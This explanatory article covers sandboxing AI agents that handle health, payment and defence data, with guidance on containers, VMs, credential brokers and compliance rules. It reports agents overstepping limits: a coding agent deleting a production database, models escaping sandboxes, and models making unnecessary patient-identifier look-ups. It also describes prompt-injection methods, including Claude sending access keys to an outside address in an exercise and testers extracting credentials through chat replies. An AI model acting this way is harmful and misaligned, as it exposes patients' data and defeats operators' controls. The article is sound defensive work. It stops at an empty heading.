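# Virtual desktops and containers as containment for AI agents that handle regulated data

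## Agents, regulated data and isolated environments

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, opening files or operating a screen. Organisations that use agents near legally protected records often run them in an isolated environment, which is a virtual desktop, container or virtual machine that holds only the files, programs and network connections the work needs. They do this to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment, and to reduce the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access.

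Hospital billing is a useful example because it requires patient records and software companies already sell agents for it. LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management* describes a product released in August 2026 that checks claims before submission, drafts corrections to claims an insurer has refused, and posts payments. Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record systems, has a billing assistant called Penny. According to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic wants future versions to complete coding and appeals independently. Most of the reported savings figures come from the vendors themselves, and no peer-reviewed study has measured how agent-run billing affects the accuracy of claims.

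### Regulated data and production data

Data is regulated when a law or binding standard restricts how it is handled. In US health care, the main category is protected health information. HHS, the US health department, defines it as information that identifies a person, or could reasonably do so, and that relates to the person's health, care or payment for care. It therefore includes hospital bills as well as diagnoses. The restrictions come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and they extend by contract to outside firms that process claims for a hospital. They do not apply to data once the identifying details have been properly removed.

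In payments, the usual example is the card number a customer gives to a shop. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose through contracts, sets the rules for storing it. In defence, a contractor may hold technical drawings that are not secret but that the US government still controls, a category called controlled unclassified information.

Production data means the live records an organisation works with, such as a hospital's current billing database, a shop's actual transactions or a contractor's working archive of drawings. The alternatives are test, masked and synthetic copies. Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, recommends that developers work only with artificial records that software generates to resemble real ones and that have been tested for traces of real patients. Regulated and production data overlap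 but are not the same. A factory's live stock list is production data that no privacy law restricts, while a test database filled with copies of real patient files is still regulated.

### One billing task from start to finish

*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) describes a recurring complaint in hospital boardrooms that, for many AI systems, nobody can say precisely where protected health information could go. The word "agent" covers both the agent program, which runs in the isolated environment and operates the tools, and the language model, which usually runs on a different company's servers. Tracing where a billing agent could send this information requires considering the two separately.

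Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A billing agent built the same way would handle a refused claim roughly as follows.

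A clerk types a request: find out why the insurer refused this claim, and draft a correction. The program combines the request with its standing instructions and a list of available tools. So far the only patient data in the environment is whatever the clerk typed, perhaps a name and a claim number. The program then sends the prompt to the model, and those details leave the environment over the network. If the hospital runs its own model, they stay on the hospital's machines. (Codex lets its user choose the address to which it sends prompts.)

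The model replies with a request to look up the claim. The program queries the live billing system and receives several records. An executive at the vendor Athelas told LA Times Studios that an agent can correct a refused claim only if it has the clinical note, the eligibility check, the payer history and the remittance, which is the insurer's account of what it paid. The patient's data is now in both the production database and the isolated environment's memory.

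To let the model use the records it has found, the agent program adds them to the prompt and sends them out of the isolated environment, so a hospital's clinical note, for example, is then on the model's server as well. Every later call resends the earlier conversation. Bolin notes that Codex resends everything partly to support zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store a customer's data. This arrangement limits how long the data remains on the server, but the data still has to go there, through a network connection that the hospital has deliberately allowed.

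Next the model calls a script that compares the billing codes with the clinical note. The script runs inside the environment and may leave a temporary file. Isolation applies most directly to this step, although it may not cover every tool. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment) restricts only the built-in command-line tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside software, must enforce their own limits. If the billing agent reached the patient database through such a tool, the sandbox would not limit which patients the agent could look up.

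Finally, the program writes the corrected claim to the billing system and shows the clerk a summary. The clerk approves the claim and it goes to the insurer. Copies of patient data remain in places that staff can easily forget. Dhiman lists logs of prompts and replies, collections of test cases, and vector stores, which are databases that hold text in numerical form for searching. Hospitals tend to leave these out of their breach response plans because nobody has recognised them as stores of patient data.

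The number of steps in an agent's task affects where a hospital should put its checks. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a research system that analyses refused claims and then passes the finished report to a separate compliance agent. In the published example, this agent replaced the claim number and the insurer's name with pseudonyms. This hides those details from whoever receives the report, but it doesn't protect data that the system read or sent to a model earlier in the task.

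Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how much a check on the final answer can miss. They gave five models clinical tasks that needed no patient identifiers, along with a tool that returned identifiers when called. The synthetic records contained planted strings, so the researchers could see whether anything the tool returned appeared in the answer. Across 374,000 trials, they varied the strictness of the written privacy policy and the wording of the request, which sometimes falsely claimed that someone had approved the access.

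Three of the models called the identifier tool in 11% to 38% of the trials that didn't require it. Under the strictest policy, the rate fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Roughly half to nine tenths of those remaining calls left no planted string in the answer, so inspecting the answers alone would have missed them. The wording of the request also mattered a great deal. Under any of the three stricter policies, a plain request led to an unnecessary call about 1% of the time or less, compared with 43% to 76% when the request falsely claimed approval. The overall rates therefore reflect how models behave under pressure more than how they behave in routine billing work.

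The other two models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls, though under one policy it skipped 15% of the look-ups that other tasks required. GPT-5.5 made no unnecessary calls under the two strictest policies. The simplest remedy that Lee and colleagues propose, which does not depend on the model, is to withhold the identifier tool from the agent when the type of task is known in advance.

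### What each environment shares with the machine outside it

Isolation applies that remedy to a whole computing environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents as running each component with explicit limits, such as a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them. Virtual desktops, containers and virtual machines all do this, but they differ in what they share with the machine outside the boundary.

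A virtual desktop runs on a remote server and sends pictures of its screen to the user's computer, which sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a white paper from a US defence industry group, recommends virtual desktops for controlled unclassified information. An engineer can work on a drawing without the laptop storing or processing it, so a stolen or infected laptop exposes less. Agents can also use virtual desktops. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes agents that have their own remote desktops and work by interpreting screenshots. For such an agent, a screenshot has the same role as the database query in the billing example, and a picture of a patient record contains the same regulated data as the text.

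A container shares the kernel of its host, the machine that runs it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and network connections for every program on the machine. The US standards agency NIST (2017) describes containers as operating system virtualisation combined with software packaging. The processes inside a container get their own restricted view of files and network. Sharing the kernel makes containers quick to start, but *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can be enough for a program to get out.

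That paper therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that run code they have written themselves. One option is gVisor, which puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel but makes code run somewhat slower. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company uses gVisor containers for code that its Claude models run in the claude.ai chat service, and that the file system lasts for one session.

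A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It shares only hardware with the real machine, or host, and a program called a hypervisor separates the two. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's own computer. The virtual machine, or guest, has its own file system and list of running processes. The user chooses a folder to mount, which means to make visible inside the guest. Nothing else on the host is visible there except Claude's own settings folder, and passwords and keys remain outside the guest.

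Virtual desktops, virtual machines and containers can be combined. Microsoft's remote desktops for agents are virtual machines, and a tool called Kata Containers runs each group of containers inside a lightweight virtual machine. "Virtual desktop" therefore describes how a user reaches an environment, while "virtual machine" and "container" describe what separates it from the host. None of the three determines what data an environment contains, so an agent in a virtual machine can read the entire billing archive if an administrator mounts it there.

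Many agents also run without isolation. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, suggests that most users run these agents without a sandbox. Its evidence is anecdotal, however, and concerns programmers, who may be less cautious than hospitals.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by a user, misbehaviour by the model, and attack from outside.

The user may be malicious or careless. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them. A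 billing clerk who asked an agent for a neighbour's records would be exploiting the same gap between the agent's access and their own.

An agent may also do something that nobody asked for. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the founder had meant the agent to do routine work in a test environment. The agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by using an access token to delete a storage volume that it assumed belonged to the test system. The hosting company later recovered the data. Because the agent had a token that worked on the live system, the separation between the two systems depended on the agent guessing correctly. Better models do not necessarily remove this risk. Anthropic reports that its more capable models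 make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Outside attackers can use prompt injection, a method particular to language models. They hide instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This can work because, in the loop described above, the program adds whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that contains the user's instructions, and the model has to work out which text to obey. In health care, the hidden instructions could arrive in the clinical notes, scanned documents or patient messages that a billing agent routinely reads. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists all three as untrusted text.

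Training makes models much more resistant to prompt injection, but repeated attacks can still succeed. Anthropic reports that in one test, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A hospital that accepts messages from the public cannot assume that an attacker will try only once.

The categories also overlap. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work and asked the employee to run it. The prompt included an instruction to read a file of access keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise imitated an outside attack, but the instruction reached the model through a legitimate user, so the model had little reason to refuse it.

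The case for isolation rests largely on examples like this one. An agent cannot leak a key that is not in its environment, whoever or whatever causes it to try. The main alternative is to have a person approve each action, but Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend isolation, but they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with work on live patient bills.

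### Kinds of evidence

Whether isolation limits these harms can be partly worked out from an environment's design, which shows what the environment would prevent if every part worked as intended. Laws and the policies of data custodians, the bodies that decide who may use a set of records, set out what an organisation must do. Product documentation lists the controls a vendor offers and which of them are on by default. However, a hospital cannot learn from any of these sources whether the controls work.

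Vulnerability reports describe a fault in a particular product, and usually its remedy, but not how often anyone lost data through it. Measuring rates requires controlled tests like the one by Lee and colleagues, and the results apply to the models and settings the researchers chose. Only records from deployed systems show what has happened to real data, and they depend on someone noticing an incident and publishing it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, October 2026) reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical and took months to discover or disclose them.

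## What isolation can guarantee by design

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, as a firm might run a supplier's tax software on its payroll. Operating systems could already stop such a program from reading files the customer had not given it access to. Lampson asked how to stop it from sending the data it was allowed to read to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem, and pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually gives the customer no sign that anything has happened.

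The strictest solution, total isolation, forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even asking the operating system to open a file is a call. He proposed instead that any program it calls must either be trusted by the customer or be confined too. The confined program must also keep no data between runs, since it could otherwise save one customer's data and hand it over later.

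Lampson sorted leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are files and similar places that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill, in which it could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine, were never meant to carry information. According to lecture notes from Portland State University (2007), the security researcher Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels would slow them unreasonably.

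For AI agents, the legitimate channels are the larger worry. In Lampson's example, a program leaks data through the bill for its services, which might carry a few dozen bits. A billing agent's ordinary prompt can carry a whole clinical note. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system. A guarantee by design therefore covers only the channels people have identified, and it assumes that every component works.

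### What an agent can reach and how data gets out

An agent can expose only data it can reach, and only through a channel that leads out of its environment. An organisation can therefore work out the worst case by listing the reachable data and the outbound channels.

The reachable set includes the files in the environment, along with any folder an administrator has mounted. It also includes whatever the agent's credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) unlock and whatever the permitted network addresses return. If the agent operates a screen, the set includes anything displayed there, such as a colleague's message that pops up over the billing system. Access to one item can also lead to others. For example, a mounted settings file may contain a database password, and the database may hold keys to other systems.

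Data can leave the environment through permitted network connections, shared folders, the clipboard and screenshots, and through logs if people outside can read them. The agent's replies and its calls to the model can also carry data out, and the agent needs both to be useful.

Blocking the network does not prevent every leak. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on AI agents by the company's own security testers. When egress rules stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, the testers could often still persuade the agent to reveal them in its chat replies.

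Removing data from the environment gives a firmer guarantee than blocking channels, because a single overlooked channel leaves everything in the environment exposed. However, the agent can't use data that has been removed.

### An insurer's agent in three arrangements

Suppose an insurer holds 3 million claims and wants an agent to find out why the insurer has started refusing more physiotherapy claims. The agent runs in a container whose allowlist contains the database server and a hosted model.

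The insurer could give the agent a password to the live database that lets it read and write. The agent can then see this morning's refusals, look up any patient's history and correct wrong codes itself. It can also disclose all 3 million claims, or delete them. The database becomes a storage channel in Lampson's sense if clinics can read parts of it through the insurer's website. An instruction hidden in a claim note might lead the agent to copy other patients' details into a field that an outsider can view. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database company Supabase, describes a demonstration by the firm General Analysis of this kind of leak. Supabase had received no report of a customer losing data this way.

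A read-only replica is a copy of the database that users can query but not change. If the insurer refreshes the replica every night and gives the agent a password that works only there, the agent can't damage a live claim or leave data in a field that clinics see. The figures may be a day old, and a clerk has to enter any corrections. But the agent can still read all 3 million claims and include them in a prompt or a reply. Supabase offers a read-only mode and still considers prompt injection its main concern there. The insurer could also restrict the account to the past year's physiotherapy claims. If there are 60,000 of these, the agent loses access to 98% of the records, with very little effect on this task.

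In the most restrictive setup, staff export 200 claims, replace the names, member numbers and bank details with invented values, and copy the file into the container. They give the agent no password and remove the database server from the allowlist. The agent can then disclose at most 200 masked claims out of the 3 million in the database.

An agent that sees only a masked sample of claims is much less useful. If a faulty rule affects 5% of claims, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten examples, which is probably enough to notice it. If the rule affects one claim in 500, the chance that the sample contains any examples is 1 − (499/500)^200, or about 33%. The agent also can't look up a patient's earlier treatment, and a clerk has to match each finding to the real claim. Masking can also fail, because a rare diagnosis, a date and a clinic may together identify one person, and a free-text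 note may contain a name the software missed.

| What the agent receives | Most it could disclose | Can it change live claims? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database password | 3 million claims | Yes | None to the task |
| Password for a nightly read-only replica | 3 million claims | No | Data up to a day old; a clerk enters corrections |
| The same, limited to one year of physiotherapy | 60,000 claims | No | No view of patients' other treatment |
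| 200 masked claims, no password | 200 masked claims | No | Rare causes missed; a clerk matches findings to real claims |

Supabase's product documentation advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. A software company can follow this advice fairly easily while it builds and tests a product. But an insurer that wants an agent to correct real claims has to give it access to production data, so it must decide which live operations to allow and for which records.

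### Keeping credentials outside the environment

A container that holds a production password does little to protect the production database. The database is usually on a different machine and accepts any request that carries a valid password. An agent can delete the claims table from inside the container by sending an ordinary command to a permitted address.

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how this happens. Railway, which hosted the data, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. Railway's API also deleted data immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production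 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

Limiting the agent's token to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, because the agent's wrong guess about the storage volume would have produced only an error message. Running the agent in a container would not have helped if the container held the original token and allowed connections to Railway. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API, so a similar deletion would now be recoverable even if the agent had a token with excessive permissions.

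The underlying problem, according to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), is that an agent that holds a credential can both use it and reveal it. Whoever obtains the credential can then use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. The usual remedy is a broker, a separate program that runs outside the agent's environment, holds the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder for the real credential. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) on the host checks the destination. If the destination exactly matches an entry on a list, the proxy inserts the real credential in one designated part of the request. It blocks the placeholder and the real credential anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and removes the credential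 from any response. If someone tricks the agent into printing all its settings, the agent can therefore reveal only the placeholder.

Anthropic adopted a similar separation after first running everything in one container. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this placed code written by Claude alongside the service's access tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain them. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing weaker tokens, but this would have relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, it moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault, and a proxy now fetches them when Claude calls a tool. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox with no general credentials, only tokens limited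 to the folders and skills the customer selected.

However, many agent systems do not use brokers. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling secrets. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) reports finding 12 keys in one agent's start-up file at a healthcare technology company that ran nine agents. One key gave access to the company's account with its model provider.

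A customer can check some of a credential broker's guarantees without special access. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists properties that a test program can check from inside the sandbox. The program should not be able to find the credential in its settings, its own outgoing requests or the usual files. The broker should attach the credential only to requests for the intended server. The sandbox should also have no cloud identity of its own that could be used in place of the credential.

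Even a perfect broker limits only some kinds of misbehaviour. In Maiti's design, an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the keys behind it. The proxy limits the number, size and destination of requests, but not which patients' records the agent may request. If the insurer's broker forwarded every database query, the agent could still read 3 million claims during its session, though nobody could steal the password to use later.

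To protect the production system from the agent itself, the broker has to accept only particular operations, such as fetching one named claim or submitting a correction for approval. It can then refuse a request to delete the claims table, whatever led the agent to make it. Jin and colleagues propose such restrictions and describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

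In May 2026 Anthropic compared the isolation in three of its products. It had matched each design to what the agent needed to access and how well the product's users could judge a risky command.

The claude.ai containers run on Anthropic's servers, so a failure there can't expose the files on a user's computer. Most of the remaining risk is to Anthropic's infrastructure and to the separation between customers. This design also prevents Claude from working on the user's own files or keeping a workspace between sessions.

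Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine inside an operating-system sandbox, which restricts a program that still uses the machine's kernel. The sandbox lets the agent write only in the chosen workspace and blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that it reduced requests for the user's approval by 84%. But the agent can still read files outside the workspace, so it may be able to reach far more than the project it is working on. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user clicking "approve" can lead to a command running without the sandbox. Anthropic accepted this dependence on the user because most Claude Code users are programmers who can read the commands.

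Office workers mostly can't, so Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Nothing outside that machine could grant an exception. The user could mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The virtual machine took longer to start than a sandbox, and security software on the host couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

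Anthropic later moved the agent program's loop of prompts and tool requests out of the virtual machine. Cowork had been unusable whenever the machine failed to start, but after the move Claude could still answer the user and help diagnose the fault. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the commands and code that Claude writes still run inside the virtual machine, under its file and network restrictions.

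That judgement holds for code but not for everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that, in local sessions, the agent loop also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly on the user's device. The virtual machine used to govern those actions, but permission checks in the application now do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found a related weakness in four open-source agents, whose file access controls ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input. The Cowork change made the product more reliable, but its guarantee for file access now depends on Anthropic's application code. Anthropic warns that newly written components have failed more often than established ones such as hypervisors, citing a fault in its own allowlist proxy.

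By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, and local sessions remained only for existing desktop installations. Each cloud session has its own temporary sandbox, and traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox can't alter. Network access is off by default for enterprise customers, and tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. This design keeps the agent's code off the user's machine but sends more of the user's data to Anthropic, whose servers process the contents of any file the agent opens on the user's computer.

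### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory for coding agents: blocking network access except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and preventing the agent from changing its configuration files, wherever they are. Configuration files can start programs that run outside the sandbox, so a change made inside the sandbox can take effect outside it.

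NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules. An agent program can inspect a command before running it, but it can't control other programs that the command goes on to start. The company also recommends six further controls:

- Prevent the agent from reading files outside the workspace.
- Put the whole development program in the sandbox, along with everything it starts.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example by using a virtual machine.
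- Ask the user to approve every exception separately, without remembering earlier approvals.
- Supply only the credentials that the current task needs, preferably short-lived ones from a broker.
- Delete or rebuild the environment regularly, so that data and credentials don't accumulate.

The last of these is a practical version of Lampson's rule against memory. Stronger isolation doesn't have to slow an agent noticeably. Maiti reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took between half a second and three seconds to reply. Reading files took 20% to 40% longer.

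NVIDIA wrote the list for programmers' computers, and an insurer should order it differently. The list only recommends restricting what an agent can read, presumably because an attacker who can write files may gain control of the whole machine. With regulated data, just reading the wrong record may be a breach. NVIDIA's later guidance, published in July 2026, is closer to the insurer's needs. Its first priority is controlling who may use the agent, followed by sandboxing, restricting egress and keeping credentials out of reach. Both lists reflect the testers' experience, and NVIDIA does not report how many agents they attacked or how often each control worked.

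### Where the model runs

A model hosted on another company's servers receives data by design, even when the tools run in the customer's own network. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a service in which the customer's machines run every tool but the results still go to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a setup in which files and secrets stay on the customer's machines, while prompts, replies and tool results go to Anthropic, which also stores the transcript.

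The customer can still limit what a tool returns, which matters more than where the tool runs. If the insurer's agent runs a script to count refusals by billing code, the script can read 200 claims inside the container and return only a table of totals to the model. If the agent opens the claims to read them, their full text reaches the model.

Under Lampson's rule, the customer must either confine the model or trust whoever runs it. A customer can't confine someone else's server, so it has to rely on trust and a contract. The available terms vary by product, and so can the company that receives the data. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that the service stores conversations and the sandbox's state, so Anthropic does not currently offer the HIPAA contract that a hospital would need before sending it patient records. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform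 on AWS*, Amazon's cloud business is the data processor when customers use Claude through its Bedrock service.

An insurer that runs the model itself inside the boundary avoids this dependence, but it needs suitable hardware and staff, and it can use only models whose developers allow self-hosting. The other outward channels stay open, so the model can still follow an instruction hidden in a claim note and copy patient records into a shared folder.

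## What laws and data custodians require of isolated environments

Isolation can count as one of the safeguards that a rule requires, or it can reduce the number of machines to which the rule applies. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, it mainly counts as a safeguard. Under the payment card standard and the US defence rules, it can also reduce the number of machines covered, which can save far more money because machines outside the boundary do not have to meet a long list of controls.

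### Health records

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle records for them to assess the risks to electronic patient records and reduce those risks to a reasonable level. They must log activity, check users' identities, control who can open the records and protect data that travels over a network. The rule leaves the choice of technology to the organisation, so a hospital can use a container as one of its safeguards but doesn't have to. Records inside a container remain subject to the rule, as do any that the agent sends to a model provider.

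Under HIPAA's breach rules, a hospital that loses properly encrypted records doesn't have to notify the patients, as long as the key is safe. The rules have no similar exemption for readable records that leave a sandbox.

In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require network segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the target date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027. Until then the existing rule applies, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). HHS published a large HIPAA rule in November 2026. It changes the Privacy Rule but not the Security Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health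 and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026), although some people have called it a security update.

The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard bears more directly on what to put in an agent's environment. An organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information it uses, discloses or requests to what it needs for the purpose. It must also decide which staff need which categories of record. The standard exempts clinicians' requests for information to treat a patient, but it covers billing. An insurer studying physiotherapy refusals would struggle to justify giving its agent all 3 million claims if 60,000 were enough.

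A container doesn't satisfy HIPAA's minimum necessary standard by itself, because an administrator can still put too many records in it. HIPAA also counts examining a record inside the organisation as a use, so an agent can exceed the minimum without disclosing anything, as several models did in the test of unnecessary access to patient identifiers.

HHS originally proposed exempting some disclosures for coordinating a patient's care from this standard. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that HHS dropped the exemption after commenters persuaded it that the change would erode public confidence in medical privacy. The standard therefore still applies to health plans that want to use agents in case management.

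### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to others that connect to them or could affect their security. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, recommends network segmentation but doesn't require it. A shop that doesn't segment its network has to treat the whole network as subject to the standard.

To exclude a machine from scope, the shop must be able to show that an attacker who took it over couldn't affect the security of the card data. This is hard to show for a computer that runs an agent. If the agent has a password for the payments database, the computer stays in scope even if no card number has ever been on it.

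When staff work remotely, the standard also requires technical controls to stop them from copying or moving full card numbers, unless they have documented authorisation and a business need. In practice this means turning off the virtual desktop's shared clipboard and shared drives for most users. Screens must also mask card numbers for anyone who doesn't need to see them in full, showing at most the digits that identify the bank and the last four. An agent that works from screenshots would then capture mostly masked numbers, unless its account has permission to see them in full.

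Firms that rely on segmentation must have in-house or outside testers try to cross the boundary at least once a year and after any change to it. Companies that provide services to other firms must do so every six months. The Security Rule requires periodic evaluations but doesn't require anyone to attack the boundary.

### Defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether US defence contractors protect government information. Level 2, the usual level for controlled unclassified information, has 110 security requirements, so companies have a strong reason to keep machines out of the assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who was told that a Level 2 assessment, including preparation and fixing any faults, would cost just under $200,000.

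The CMMC rule (32 CFR 170.19) excludes from its scope a computer that connects to a virtual desktop if its configuration prevents it from processing, storing or transmitting controlled information beyond the keyboard, video and mouse signals. The contractor must be ready to justify the exclusion.

The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the virtual desktop server must block copying and pasting, file transfers and any other exchange of data with the user's computer. The user must not be able to save, print or copy controlled information onto that computer, including by taking screenshots. Login must use a second factor that is separate from the computer, such as a hardware token. The contractor must also verify the configuration, because a virtual desktop product with its convenience features left on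 doesn't qualify.

The exclusion covers only the user's computer. The contractor still has to protect and assess the virtual desktop, because it holds the controlled information. Slides from the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) apply the same principle to virtual desktops that an outside IT firm runs for a contractor. A laptop excluded from an assessment can still be unsafe. ND-ISAC advises contractors to keep security controls on the user's computer and describes virtual desktops as a complement to those controls.

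### An assistant that can read the screen

Suppose an engineer uses a laptop to open a controlled drawing in a virtual desktop. The clipboard, shared drives and printers are off, so the drawing never reaches the laptop as a file. The laptop also runs an AI assistant. When the engineer asks it a question, the assistant sends a screenshot to a model on another company's server.

Under the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), processing includes accessing information, storing includes holding it in a computer's memory, and transmitting means transferring it from one asset to another. When the assistant captures the screen, it accesses the drawing, holds a copy in the laptop's memory, and transmits that copy to the model provider. The laptop therefore appears to lose its exclusion and become subject to all 110 requirements.

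This is an inference from general wording. The Department's published answers about virtual desktops address screenshots but not AI assistants, and the scoping guide has no legal force of its own.

The regulation excuses only the signals sent to the virtual desktop client, the program that displays the remote screen. A contractor could object that it is arbitrary to count reading the picture but not displaying it, since every laptop showing a virtual desktop already has the picture in its memory. But the assistant is a different program making its own copy, and the Department's condition about screenshots seems to exist to prevent that.

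The contractor could also forbid staff to use the assistant while the virtual desktop is open. The regulation has a category for machines that could handle controlled information but that company policy bars from doing so. These machines are still in scope, though assessors usually examine them only lightly. The Department's answer on virtual desktops is stricter, because it counts the computer as handling controlled information if the configuration allows it to.

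Running the model on the laptop would avoid sending the drawing to a provider, but the assistant would still capture the drawing. To keep the exclusion, the contractor would have to remove the assistant or configure the virtual desktop so that its window appears blank to other programs. The contractor could test that configuration by asking the assistant to describe the drawing.

The contractor could instead move the assistant into the virtual desktop. The laptop would then stay out of scope, but a cloud provider that received the screenshots would have to meet the US government's FedRAMP Moderate security baseline for cloud services or an equivalent. Encrypting the screenshots wouldn't remove this obligation, because the Department treats encrypted controlled information as controlled.

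Removing the sensitive parts of the drawing before the assistant sees it may not be possible either. At the hearing MeriTalk covered, the co-owner of a precision manufacturer said that engineering drawings can't be redacted without losing details needed to make the part.

### Who checks compliance

Most defence contractors currently decide mainly for themselves whether a laptop qualifies. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement in November 2026, but the Department of War (2026) suspended that phase in July, and the suspension was still in place on November 18. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* keep the self-assessments, the duty to protect the information and selected government-led assessments.

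A company with a good score may still have security faults. Under the CMMC rule, a contractor can receive conditional Level 2 status with 80% of the maximum score if it fixes the remaining problems within 180 days, although it can't postpone certain requirements. An assessor may also mark a requirement as met when the control has a temporary deficiency that the company is correcting under a suitable plan. The Department doesn't publish a list of companies that have passed, so outsiders can't check whether certified companies leak less data than uncertified ones.

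Compliance documents can therefore show that a contractor had to disable the clipboard, and perhaps that someone recorded it as disabled. They don't measure how often controlled information leaks. The yearly penetration test of a merchant's network segmentation comes closer to measuring leaks, but it tests one company's boundary on one occasion, and the report normally stays private.

### Stricter rules from data custodians

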